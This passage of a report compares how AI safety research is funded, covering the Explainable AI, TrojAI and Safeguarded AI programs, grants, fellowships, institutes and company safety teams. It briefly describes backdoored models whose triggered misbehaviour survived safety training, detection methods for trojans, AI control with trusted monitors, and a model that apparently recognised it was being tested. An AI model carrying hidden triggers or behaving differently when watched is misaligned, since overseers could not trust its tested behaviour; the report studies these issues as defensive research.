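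The Naval Research Laboratory instead developed a system for scoring each team's user studies on features such as the choice of task, participants and analysis. The scoring probably improved the studies, but it couldn't show whose explanations worked best. Suppose one team's explanations raise users' accuracy from 60% to 70% at predicting what a robot will do, and another team's raise it from 80% to 85% at spotting errors in image labels. Both studies might be excellent, but nobody could tell from them which technique to use.

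About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, roughly 10,800 of them unsupervised, many through online services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. One team compared four combinations of two kinds of explanation and found that none was clearly best. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants in the program recall that it was hard to find reasonable quantitative measures of whether an explanation had helped, and hard to get people to accept and trust AI.

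When the program ended in 2021, its managers concluded that no single explanation technique suits everyone, since a doctor and a patient need different explanations of the same diagnosis. They also found that training a system to explain itself made it more accurate in some cases, although they had assumed a trade-off between explanation and accuracy. They thought the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in how people use computers. This fits the case for integrated teams, but it was only the managers' impression, and well-run teams may be both more effective and better at recruiting people from other fields.

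### What became of Explainable AI's methods

The program's final product was a public toolkit of its code, papers and reports. It collects the teams' separate work but doesn't combine it into a single result.

The program's work on measurement has lasted better. Early discussions with its developers led to a scorecard that ranks explanations by how much they help users make sense of a system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites both the scorecard and the history of the program written by its managers, while arguing that the field is overdue for a change of direction.

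Researchers applied some of the technical work to AI security. One Explainable AI team built a tool for inspecting training data that someone had tampered with, and used it on data from TrojAI. At least one TrojAI team looked for tampering by examining attribution patterns, which show how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Explainable AI's developers had worked extensively on similar methods.

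The Explainable AI program is only a loose precedent for today's alignment research. It aimed to explain systems such as image classifiers and navigation robots to the people using them, not to catch a model that was deceiving its developers. Its managers wrote in 2021 that the AI apocalypse had become a distant curiosity, a judgement few AI safety researchers would share now.

### TrojAI

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has hidden in an AI model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a model that recognises road signs might work perfectly except when a stop sign has a certain sticker on it, and then mistake the sign for something else. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started TrojAI in 2020 to research how to tell whether a finished model contains a trojan. It focused on finished models because many organisations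 use models that others have trained and have no access to the training data.

The trojan problem is close to a central problem in alignment, since a model could also behave well in every test and badly later without anyone having tampered with it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) mentions experiments in which researchers trained language models to misbehave on a trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

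Four teams of companies, universities and research institutes developed detectors. A separate group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), created the models and ran the tests. IARPA didn't ask anyone to merge the four teams' methods, and the tests were the only thing that connected them.

The testers organised the work into rounds, each on one kind of model. At the start of a typical round, they published a set of models and identified which had trojans, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept other models secret. Each team sent its detector to NIST as self-contained software with a standard interface. NIST ran it on the secret models, using a machine with no internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Researchers outside the program could enter too. The testers considered sending the secret models to the teams but decided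 against it because people might then find trojans by hand, and the program needed automatic detectors.

The program scored detectors in several ways, one of which is known as ROC-AUC. A detector gives each model a suspicion score, and the testers compare every model that has a trojan with every clean one:

ROC-AUC = (pairs in which the model with the trojan gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

Suppose a detector scores three trojaned models at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, and the trojaned model scores higher in eight of them, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.5.

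By the end, the testers had built 27 sets of models for tasks such as recognising images, answering questions and detecting malicious software. The sets contained 19,264 models in total, about half of them with trojans.

### Comparing teams without merging their work

The shared test allowed very different methods to be compared directly. Some detectors used weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. Others used trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis was fast and did best on small models, while trigger inversion took much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

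A shared test let the teams work as separately as holders of individual grants while the program manager still learned which approach worked where. The teams could have worked this out by meeting regularly and agreeing on common experiments, but that would have taken up their time and might have pushed them towards similar methods. Most of the coordination work fell to the testers, who had to train thousands of models and keep the test machines running.

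The standard interface later let the testers combine detectors into ensembles, which pool the verdicts of their members. They found that ensembles of detectors from different teams did better than ensembles from a single team, as one would expect if teams make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

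Combining detectors improved scores on the main test, but results varied on a further set of held-back models, so the benefit may not carry over to new kinds of model. Pooling the detectors' verdicts is also a shallow form of integration, because no team has to change its method in response to what another has learned.

### What a shared test can miss

A leaderboard rewards teams only for their test results, which are the measurable task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted, learning peculiarities of one round's models that didn't hold elsewhere. Many were extremely sensitive to details such as how long the testers had trained a model. A detector for image models often failed on language models, and adapting it took substantial work.

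To look for this problem, the testers tried detectors on trojans that worked less reliably than those in the official rounds. In a round on question answering, detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, the best entries from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test, but on 12 models with less reliable trojans their scores varied widely, and the worst was not much better than guessing.

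Those perfect scores came from a test of just 12 models, because large models are expensive to produce. If half of them had trojans and suspicion scores follow a bell curve, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 would get a perfect score on this test about one time in five. An earlier round on simpler language models used 504 models for the same purpose. A shared test therefore becomes less informative as the systems grow, unless the funder spends more on testing.

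The testers also found that some clean models have natural weaknesses that look like trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. These weaknesses caused false alarms, but they also meant that methods for finding sabotage could help find ordinary safety flaws.

### Who used TrojAI's results

IARPA extended the program in 2022 and added work on removing trojans, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Removal remains unsolved. Teams found ways to weaken a trojan while keeping most of the model's normal performance, but they couldn't be sure that a treated model was clean.

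The program's models and test methods have had some use outside the teams that produced them, as the Explainable AI project shows. Reese and colleagues say that the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but that outside researchers took part less than the program had hoped. Their chapter on commercial and governmental impact describes possible attacks and recommends defences, but gives no example of an organisation that screens its models with one of the detectors.

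The detectors may already be out of date. The largest models in the program had about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Reese and colleagues warn that traditional detection isn't computationally feasible for today's large language models. The testers got promising results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. The best probe for each trojan averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.935 at recognising when the trojan was active. But training these probes required examples of the trojan in action, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

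### Safeguarded AI's original plan

Safeguarded AI needed its teams to build different parts of one system, whereas TrojAI's teams could work separately because each was building a complete detector. ARIA, which also helps fund the Alignment Project, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with David Dalrymple as director. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, the program aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would understand the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent and keep it within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped that working examples would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

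For an electricity grid, experts would work with AI to write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. A powerful AI in a secure facility would then design a controller for the grid, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small, trusted program could do it. If verification failed while the grid was running, a more cautious backup controller would take over. The guarantee would only be as good as the model, so if the model left out storms, the proof wouldn't cover them.

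ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. The tools teams would create a language for models, specifications and proofs, software to store and check them, and interfaces for human experts. Machine-learning researchers would adapt leading AI systems to write the models, search for proofs and train the controllers. The applications teams would test the whole system in areas such as energy and medical supply chains.

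One new non-profit organisation was to do all the machine-learning work, with an award of £18m, almost a third of the program's £59m. It would also connect the program's other parts and be the main customer for several of them. In its April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA planned for the organisation to sign off the requirements for the software and interfaces in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. The applications teams would use what the organisation built and provide benchmarks for judging whether it had succeeded.

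### The cancelled £18m award

ARIA began looking for this organisation in August 2024, when its *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) invited expressions of interest. ARIA planned for Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, the program's scientific director, to support the winner. In 2025 it funded a few teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, then opened the main competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October.

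ARIA announced on 28 November that it had stopped the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected over the previous year. He thought many of the capabilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably not find a team worth funding. He mentioned this to a colleague and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive on a call soon after.

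Dalrymple recalled that the application deadline was close at the time. Unless ARIA had extended that deadline, it must have made the decision before 1 October, about two months before the announcement.

### Useful redirection

ARIA had good reasons to stop, and its forecast has held up well so far. For example, an AI model described in the May 2026 program thesis rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of biology software by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. An organisation that spent 2026 adapting late-2025 models might have ended up with something worse than what anyone could buy.

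A grant committee that had spent over a year planning an £18m award would probably have felt obliged to make it. Dalrymple could drop the award and keep the money in the program, where ARIA used it to expand the tools.

The expanded tools have a wider purpose than the original ones, which is to let large numbers of AI agents write software and mathematical models that come with proofs, while people check the specifications. AI companies might also use the tools in training, because a model can pass a test suite by handling only the cases in it, but a proof has to cover every case. This would give the tools users that the original plan didn't depend on.

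### Loss of the integrating piece

The case against the decision is that better AI models can do only one of the cancelled organisation's two jobs. AI may be able to write the models and proofs, but it can't negotiate requirements with the tools teams or take responsibility for maintaining the code after the program ends in 2027. AI companies also have no obligation to make their systems work with ARIA's tools.

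In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA says it is still trying to figure out the tools' maintenance, documentation, standards and governance after the program, including who will do this work.

Integration is also a challenge within the tools part of the program. ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, in fields from probability to category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Together, the projects must produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described this document as an intended output, although at least seven of the projects had closed. Those projects may have closed on schedule, but the people who remain will have to fit the closed projects' ideas into the document.

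The original plan was to hand this definition to the software teams in September 2026. With the machine-learning organisation gone, nobody outside the tools teams was waiting to build on it in the same way. The most valuable thing the program lost was probably a future user who could complain about a missing feature early enough for somebody to fix it.

### The cost to applicants

Applicants had already done a lot of work by the time ARIA stopped. ARIA had asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages, including plans for governance, security and recruitment and, ideally, written commitments from people who would join if the application succeeded. Applicants also needed at least £3.6m in conditional pledges from other funders. Five applicants with different backers would have needed £18m in pledges between them, as much as the award.

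ARIA set aside up to £1m for as many as five teams to prepare proposals, with one or two people working full-time on each. If all five places were filled, this comes to between 17.5 and 35 person-months of work. Other teams could apply at their own expense. Universities and for-profit companies couldn't receive the award directly, so many applicants must have been planning organisations that would exist only if they won. Some of that planning may be useful elsewhere, but a governance structure designed around ARIA's requirements is hard to reuse.

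In April 2025, ARIA had warned applicants that it might fund nobody, and had asked them to allow for general improvements in AI when predicting their own progress. By stopping before the deadline, it also spared them interviews for an award they probably wouldn't have got. But when a funder can change direction this quickly, some good teams may decide not to spend months on future proposals, particularly if they have no other income.

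A less wasteful approach would be to ask for a short proposal first and require outside pledges only after the funder has chosen a likely winner. ARIA could also have published in advance what level of AI progress would make the award unnecessary. Applicants could then have followed the same evidence as Dalrymple and stopped work sooner.

### The turn to cybersecurity

The cancellation affected the rest of the program within months. In early 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in areas such as energy and transport. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them. One of the existing project teams had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and was building mathematical models of those supply chains.

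Dalrymple then became a technical adviser to the program, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it since before its launch, took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann dropped the hope of an early international consensus on gatekeepers and aimed instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because an earlier DARPA program had already shown that software with mathematical proofs of its key properties can withstand sustained attacks by security experts, even when running on a crewed helicopter. But writing the proofs took a great deal of work, which AI might now do much faster.

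In its summer 2026 call, ARIA sought "blue teams" to build secure software and a "red team" to attack it. By early December, ARIA had not announced the winners but had opened another call for blue teams, with quarterly application reviews. These teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner will try to break each system they build.

The central partner restores some of the integration that the program lost, because every team will get criticism from the same outsider while there is still time to act on it. The teams' results may not be comparable, though. If one team builds a firewall and another builds an encryption library, the firewall might survive more attacks because it is better or because it is simpler. In this respect, the central partner is more like Explainable AI's evaluators than TrojAI's, who gave every team in a round the same task.

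### Comparing the three programs

| | Explainable AI | TrojAI | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Users need explanations to know when to trust AI | Tests on a finished model can reveal hidden triggers | Mathematical proofs can make powerful AI safe to use |
| Parts | 11 developer teams, a psychology team and an evaluator | Four detector teams and a testing group | Tools, machine learning and applications |
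| Planned connection | A model of explanation and two common problems | A hidden test with a standard interface | One machine-learning organisation |
| What happened to it | The model proved too hard, and managers dropped the common problems | It lasted throughout the program | ARIA cancelled it |
| Main output | User studies, measures and a toolkit | Detectors, test methods and 19,264 models | Tools still in development |
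| Evidence of use | Later research on explanations and AI security | Outside research, though less than hoped | Too early to tell |

TrojAI's connection may have lasted because it only required each team to follow a software standard. The Explainable AI plan, by contrast, depended on a scientific advance, and Safeguarded AI's plan depended on an organisation that didn't exist yet. A funder might reasonably conclude that it should start with a shared test and add closer integration later.

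But TrojAI also had an easier problem to test. The testers inserted the trojans themselves, so they knew the right answer for every model. Nobody has a comparable answer key for whether an explanation is good or whether an advanced model has acceptable goals. The shared test may have resulted from the problem being well defined, rather than being the reason the program stayed coherent.

Three programs with no comparison group are not enough to separate these explanations. The histories also come mainly from people who ran the programs. Even unbiased success stories would be weak evidence about whether the program-manager model works better than grants. Suppose grants lead to a widely used test 40% of the time, and managed programs either do so 60% of the time or are no better than grants. One success would make an undecided person only 60% confident that managed programs are better. It would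 take eight successes in a row to raise their confidence above 95%.

Case studies are more useful for showing that something can happen, since a single case is enough. Safeguarded AI shows that a public funder can abandon its largest planned award after a few conversations, and TrojAI shows that separate teams' work can be combined later if the teams share an interface. The evidence for Safeguarded AI is especially good because ARIA published its milestones and application rules before it changed course, so nobody could adjust them with hindsight.

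TrojAI's testers also ran cross-team and single-team ensembles on the same hidden models, so a difference in the models can't explain the difference in scores. The same method could compare funding structures. A funder could randomly assign teams from one applicant pool to a managed program or to ordinary grants, then run all their detectors on the same hidden test. TrojAI's leaderboard was open to outsiders and could have hosted such an experiment, but the outside teams decided for themselves whether to enter.

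## The record of AI safety grants, fellowships, institutes and company teams

Program managers control only a small part of the money for AI safety. A public 2026 dataset lists 79 grants and government budgets from 2005 to mid-2026, worth about $764 million. ARIA's Safeguarded AI and a DARPA program on defending AI systems against deception account for about 11% of the total. Most of the rest supports separate projects, fellowships, institutes and funds that pass money on to others. The dataset excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

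### Who pays

| Funder | Type | Recorded amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropy | $177m |
| UK AISI | Government | $159m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Philanthropy | $144m |
| ARIA | Government | $74m |
| Future of Life Institute | Philanthropy | $39m |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government | $37m |
| 14 others | Mixed | $134m |

Until about 2020, nearly all the recorded money came from philanthropy, and most of that from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Governments then became major funders. The dataset's compiler concludes that they overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this depends on what counts as funding. Over the whole period, philanthropies account for $415 million and governments for $339 million. About three-quarters of the government figure consists of four announced budgets: £100m for UK AISI's early work, £59m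 for Safeguarded AI, and multi-year budgets for the Canadian and Australian institutes. These budgets also pay for civil servants who test AI models, so only part of the money reaches outside researchers. The dataset also counts the whole Alignment Project as government money, although OpenAI alone contributed about a fifth of its funding.

The philanthropic figure is uncertain too. Coefficient Giving's listed grants add up to $177 million, but its annual totals add up to about $305 million. With the larger figure, philanthropy's share of the total rises from 54% to 61%.

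Funders don't always deliver the money they announce. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged about $160 million when it launched in 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, and the dataset includes only $18.7 million in traceable AI safety grants from the fund, some of which recipients had to return. A fall in the value of AI companies might also reduce future philanthropic funding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several large donors depend heavily on that value.

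It's also easy to count money or people twice. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes a spring 2026 project for MATS, a large fellowship program, that tried to count the staff and spending of every AI safety organisation. Some people held senior positions at several organisations at once. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups, so the same dollar could appear in three budgets.

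### Has interpretability outgrown its funding?

The dataset's most striking claim is that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants would predict. The calculation compares a topic's share of papers with its share of money:

R = (papers on the topic / papers in the field) ÷ (grants for the topic / grants in the field)

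A topic with 5% of the papers and 5% of the money scores 1. Interpretability scores 36.9 because searches find hundreds of papers on it a year, but the dataset has only $1.04 million in grants for it.

Because this figure is so small, the ratio is very sensitive to missing money. Another $40 million or so would bring the ratio down to 1. The dataset records a $50 million investment in Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, but leaves it out of the calculation because investors expect a return. Including it would eliminate the gap. The calculation also excludes $84 million in grants that the compiler couldn't assign to a topic, and adding about half of that would have the same effect.

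Core funding is also hard to trace by topic. If a funder gives an institute $5 million for general work and the institute spends $2 million of it on interpretability, a database of grants by topic will likely miss the $2 million. Company spending is probably a larger omission. Chris Olah and colleagues, at OpenAI and later Anthropic, did much of the best-known interpretability research, and their salaries never appear as grants. Universities also pay many of the academics who write the papers.

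The opposite claim, that funding for AI governance has outpaced publications, has a similar problem. The compiler counted papers on a preprint server, but policy researchers often write reports and briefings for officials. A funder can't tell from either ratio which topic needs more money.

Some money is also assigned to the wrong topic. Grants for evaluations, meaning tests of what AI models can do, appear to jump from nothing before 2024 to $97 million by the end of 2025. More than a third of that is the Canadian institute's entire budget, even though the institute also helps pay for the Alignment Project.

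The dataset is more reliable on the growth of the field. A search that counts each safety paper only once finds 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. About 4.6 times as many papers appeared per year in 2024–25 as in 2022–23, while recorded grants grew by only about 40%. Universities and companies probably paid for much of the new work, and more researchers probably began to describe their work as safety, since grantees are very unlikely to have become three times as productive in two years.

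An evaluator would need to know who received each grant and what they produced to connect money with results. The dataset has no separate field for recipients. Manifund's *Trace*, another public database of AI safety grants, lists them and would be a better starting point.

### Sixty separate projects

The Alignment Project is the best-documented large program of separate grants in the field. According to UK AISI, applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project funded about 7.5% of the applications, which makes it roughly as selective as ARPA-E. At the first stage, reviewers kept one application in eight, judging relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. Of the applicants who reached the second stage and worked with UK AISI staff on their plans, 59% won a grant.

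This process must have taken applicants a lot of time. If the first application took three working days and the full proposal another fifteen, applicants would have spent about 3,900 days in total, or 17 working years. At £100,000 for a year of a researcher's time, £27m pays for 270 years, so applying would have taken about 6% as much time as the grants funded. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on finding people the funder didn't already know.

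The funded projects have little to do with one another, and the three described here could each succeed or fail without affecting the others. LawZero plans to train one component to propose hypotheses and another to check them, both communicating in ordinary language people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT will study, among other things, what happens when a designer can choose what an AI system remembers. A Stanford team will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the method will produce.

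The funders wanted this variety. OpenAI said it hoped to support "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's main methods stop working. It also said its money would not influence which projects won funding.

When projects vary widely, people may not notice that one project's result could help another. If the Stanford method works, for example, LawZero might want to use it, but nobody in either project is responsible for finding out whether it could. UK AISI offered grantees access to experts who were well placed to notice such connections, but several members of their team have since left for Resolution.

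So far, the program has produced only awards and plans. Its grantees have had less than a year, while the Hughes investigators took four or five years to outperform their comparison group. The loss of the second round is a clearer disappointment, since nothing protected any researcher who had spent the spring preparing an application. UK AISI expects to run other academic grant programs instead.

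### The $40 million call

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million within five months. Applicants began with a statement of no more than 300 words, which is much less work than a full proposal and resembles the short first stage that ARPA-E uses.

The call covered problems such as models that behave well only during testing, but let applicants choose their methods. The Air Force results suggest that this level of detail is sensible. However, nobody seems to have published an evaluation of what the call produced. Even Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety in the previous year is unclear. Its grants database shows about $28 million, but the organisation itself gives a figure of about $50 million.

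Companies have begun to offer much smaller awards. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, Tinker, to people who study the safety of models that anyone can download. The lab suggests topics but accepts others. Credits cost a company less than cash and help researchers who already have a salary, but they can't replace the salary of someone who would have to leave another job. They also favour projects that suit the company's product.

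### Fellowships

A fellowship costs far less than a project grant. Pivotal's London program, described in *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, gives each fellow a stipend of £6,000–8,000, £2,000 for accommodation and at least £2,500 for computing. The average Alignment Project grant, £450,000, would cover those payments for about 40 fellows. But this comparison leaves out the cost of travel, office space and, most importantly, mentors. Pivotal's mentors come from organisations such as Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and UK AISI, which therefore pay part of the program's cost.

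Most Pivotal fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, and about 70% of recent fellows have continued on funded extensions of up to six months. An extension suggests somebody thought the work was worth continuing, but it doesn't show that the fellowship caused the fellow to stay in research. If a program selects capable people, many of them would continue in research anyway. Informal counts of how many former fellows stay in AI safety have the same weakness, and at least one had no fixed definition of an AI safety job.

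Fellowships may also give newcomers less freedom than the name suggests. In a discussion on *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, one commenter wrote that MATS mentors mostly choose their own fellows and increasingly want to do empirical research. MATS influences the research mainly through its choice of mentors. A funder that wants more theory would therefore have to find more theorists willing to supervise fellows, because telling the fellows to be bolder would achieve little.

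In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg used this connection to study the field's priorities. He collected the projects and mentors listed by MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with its research themes. He describes the projects as senior researchers' bets on what the next generation should work on. The lists are good evidence of demand for junior researchers, but they cover planned projects, so they don't show which ones worked. Counting projects also gives one person's part-time project the same weight as one that occupies three people for months.

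Fellowships are an obvious way to recruit people before they specialise, an approach that Myers's estimates support. But if established mentors choose both the projects and the people, new researchers will tend to specialise in what the field already does.

### Institutes with core funding

Core-funded institutes are older than most of the field's grant programs, and their histories differ widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it helped establish the study of risks from advanced AI. It closed in 2024, several years after the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. Although its donors could pay for research, they couldn't make the university create posts.

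The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had core funding and no university restrictions, which allowed it to pursue an unusual idea for a decade. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical theories of how an ideal decision-maker would reason. In 2024 it turned to communications and policy because its leaders had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It's hard to find AI developers who use the results of its mathematical work, which may mean that the idea was wrong, or only that nobody yet knows how to apply it.

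Redwood Research has had more visible influence. Open Philanthropy gave it about $25 million between 2021 and 2023, and the FTX Future Fund added $6.6 million. Redwood first worked on training a model to avoid describing injuries, then on interpretability, and by the end of 2023 on what it called AI control. The aim of this work is to use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. Other organisations have since adopted the idea, and one of the Alignment Project's two main challenges closely resembles it.

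Redwood's history fits what Manso's theory predicts when a funder tolerates early failure. The organisation dropped its first projects, kept its funding and found something more useful. A grant restricted to the injury project would have made that change harder. But one success doesn't show that core funding usually works this way, and people remember Redwood partly because its third attempt succeeded.

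Non-profit research can also turn into a product. Ought began as an alignment research organisation and developed Elicit, an AI tool that helps researchers find and read papers. In 2023 it moved Elicit into a separate company, which later raised $22 million from investors. Ought spent about $10 million over its lifetime and got $8 million back by selling its Elicit shares, according to an estimate in a comment on the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. Elicit is a useful result, since scientists now use it, but it's less clear that it makes AI safer.

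### Resolution's case for size

Resolution's founders write in its launch announcement that none of the existing groups working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train the largest models. They blame this partly on scale, since small non-profits can't afford the engineers and large amounts of computing needed to automate research.

The founders also expect their separate lines of research to fill gaps in one another. One founding group, Timaeus, studies how neural networks learn. Its work might show when during training a model's behaviour is easiest to change, but not what that behaviour should be. Research on supervising very capable systems could supply that, but it depends on knowing what models are likely to learn. The founders worked together on this problem before they merged, which is better evidence than a promise to collaborate.

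Security is another reason for research organisations to be large. AI companies may hold back their most capable models for some time, or share them only with organisations that can protect them. A large organisation could build one secure system for many research teams, while twenty small organisations would each have to build their own.

Resolution's founders know that a large organisation can lose what makes small teams good. Putting each research director in charge of an area should protect variety, but it also gives directors some freedom to ignore each other. If the areas end up publishing separately, Resolution will be a group of teams working in parallel on a shared budget.

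Resolution says Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant six weeks after their first conversation. Coefficient Giving could move that fast because it was judging people with long records in a small field. An open competition could hardly have been as quick, but without one, nobody can compare Resolution with what other teams might have proposed for $160 million.

The grant's conditions on hiring and computing are milestones for growth rather than research, so they should put little pressure on researchers to publish early, but they could encourage Resolution to hire quickly. Resolution expects to pay well above non-profit salaries and admits that it may take experienced people whom other new organisations need. It also doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need much supervision. Under Kremer's model, strong researchers should achieve more together, but smaller teams may lose part of what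 Resolution gains. Resolution plans to offset this by making some grants to them and sharing its tools.

So far, Resolution has a team, a plan and the money, but it may not succeed even if its structure is right. Its founders say that all their research bets could fail and that automation may not work in time.

### Company teams

The most widely used result in alignment came from company researchers. In 2017, staff at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that they could train AI systems using people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. This method, which became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard part of training commercial chatbots. In the 2026 dataset, the number of papers on RLHF and related methods rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

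OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in general support that March. The paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came out only three months later, so the grant can't have contributed much to it. Companies adopted RLHF because it made their products more helpful as well as better behaved. A safety method that makes a product slower or more expensive lacks that advantage, so RLHF is weak evidence that companies will use whatever their safety teams discover.

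Company teams have unusually direct access to users. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. It had already used the method to inspect Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, it found signs that the model had detected it was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. An outside team would have needed access to the model and someone at the company willing to act on the result.

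Working inside a company also makes a safety team dependent on the company's leaders. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

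The promise was less generous than it sounded because it was for a fixed amount of computing power at a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5% of the total three years later. People familiar with the team told reporters that it never received the promised amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote at the time that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

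The team did produce research. Its best-known experiment asked whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model, as people may one day have to do with AI systems smarter than themselves. The researchers fine-tuned a strong model on answers from a weaker one, and measured the share of the performance gap it recovered:

share recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the supervisor's answers, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 84% and 90%, the student recovers 80% of the gap. The researchers trained GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, and it performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to the real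 problem.

OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, so closing Superalignment didn't end all of its work. But the work no longer had a single group with its own leaders and a claim on resources. If the company broke a promise of computing power, its own staff could only complain or leave, whereas an outside funder with a contract might have been able to enforce the promise.

Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to build nothing but a safe superintelligent system. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* report that it has raised $3 billion and has an estimated 50 employees. The $3 billion is about four times the total of all grants in the 2026 dataset. The company's public output in spring 2026 was a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. It may have made progress in private, but nobody outside the company can use or check it.

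### Promises and results

| Funding | What the funder or team promised | What outsiders could see by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Research from 60 projects and a second round in summer 2026 | A list of awards; no second round |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40m for technical safety research | Grants, but no public evaluation |
| Pivotal fellowship | Mentored research and a route into the field | Short papers and reports; funded extensions for about 70% |
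| Core funding for Redwood | General support, with no fixed result | Control research that other organisations use |
| Resolution | Stronger reasons for confidence in alignment, from 40 to 80 staff | A founding team and a $160m grant |
| Superalignment | A solution within four years, with 20% of computing power | Several papers; OpenAI closed the team after ten months |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligent system | A short public statement |

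The largest awards have the fewest visible results so far, mostly because they are new or secret. Redwood has had five years and Resolution only six months. The older cases are also judged with hindsight. A similar table made in 2022 would have listed abandoned projects for Redwood and a very large pledge for the FTX Future Fund.

### Does funding discourage ambition?

Researchers disagree about whether the field's funding rewards cautious work. In May 2026, Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that most AI safety researchers should choose more ambitious problems, but that jobs and funding push them toward less ambitious ones. He wanted to thank people who had taken the risk and got little reward for it.

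In later replies, Braun explained that ambitious proposals are hard to judge because they rarely have good short-term milestones. One of his examples, a researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might behave, does have funding but could, in Braun's opinion, earn more than ten times as much at an AI company.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed about jobs but not about funding. He thought the community was already too trusting of new and ambitious ideas, and that interpretability researchers' ambitions had probably made their work worse. Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for people using mathematical methods to get stronger guarantees of safety, which was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in a year. The 2026 dataset roughly supports the comparison, as it lists $35 million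 for that fund in 2025.

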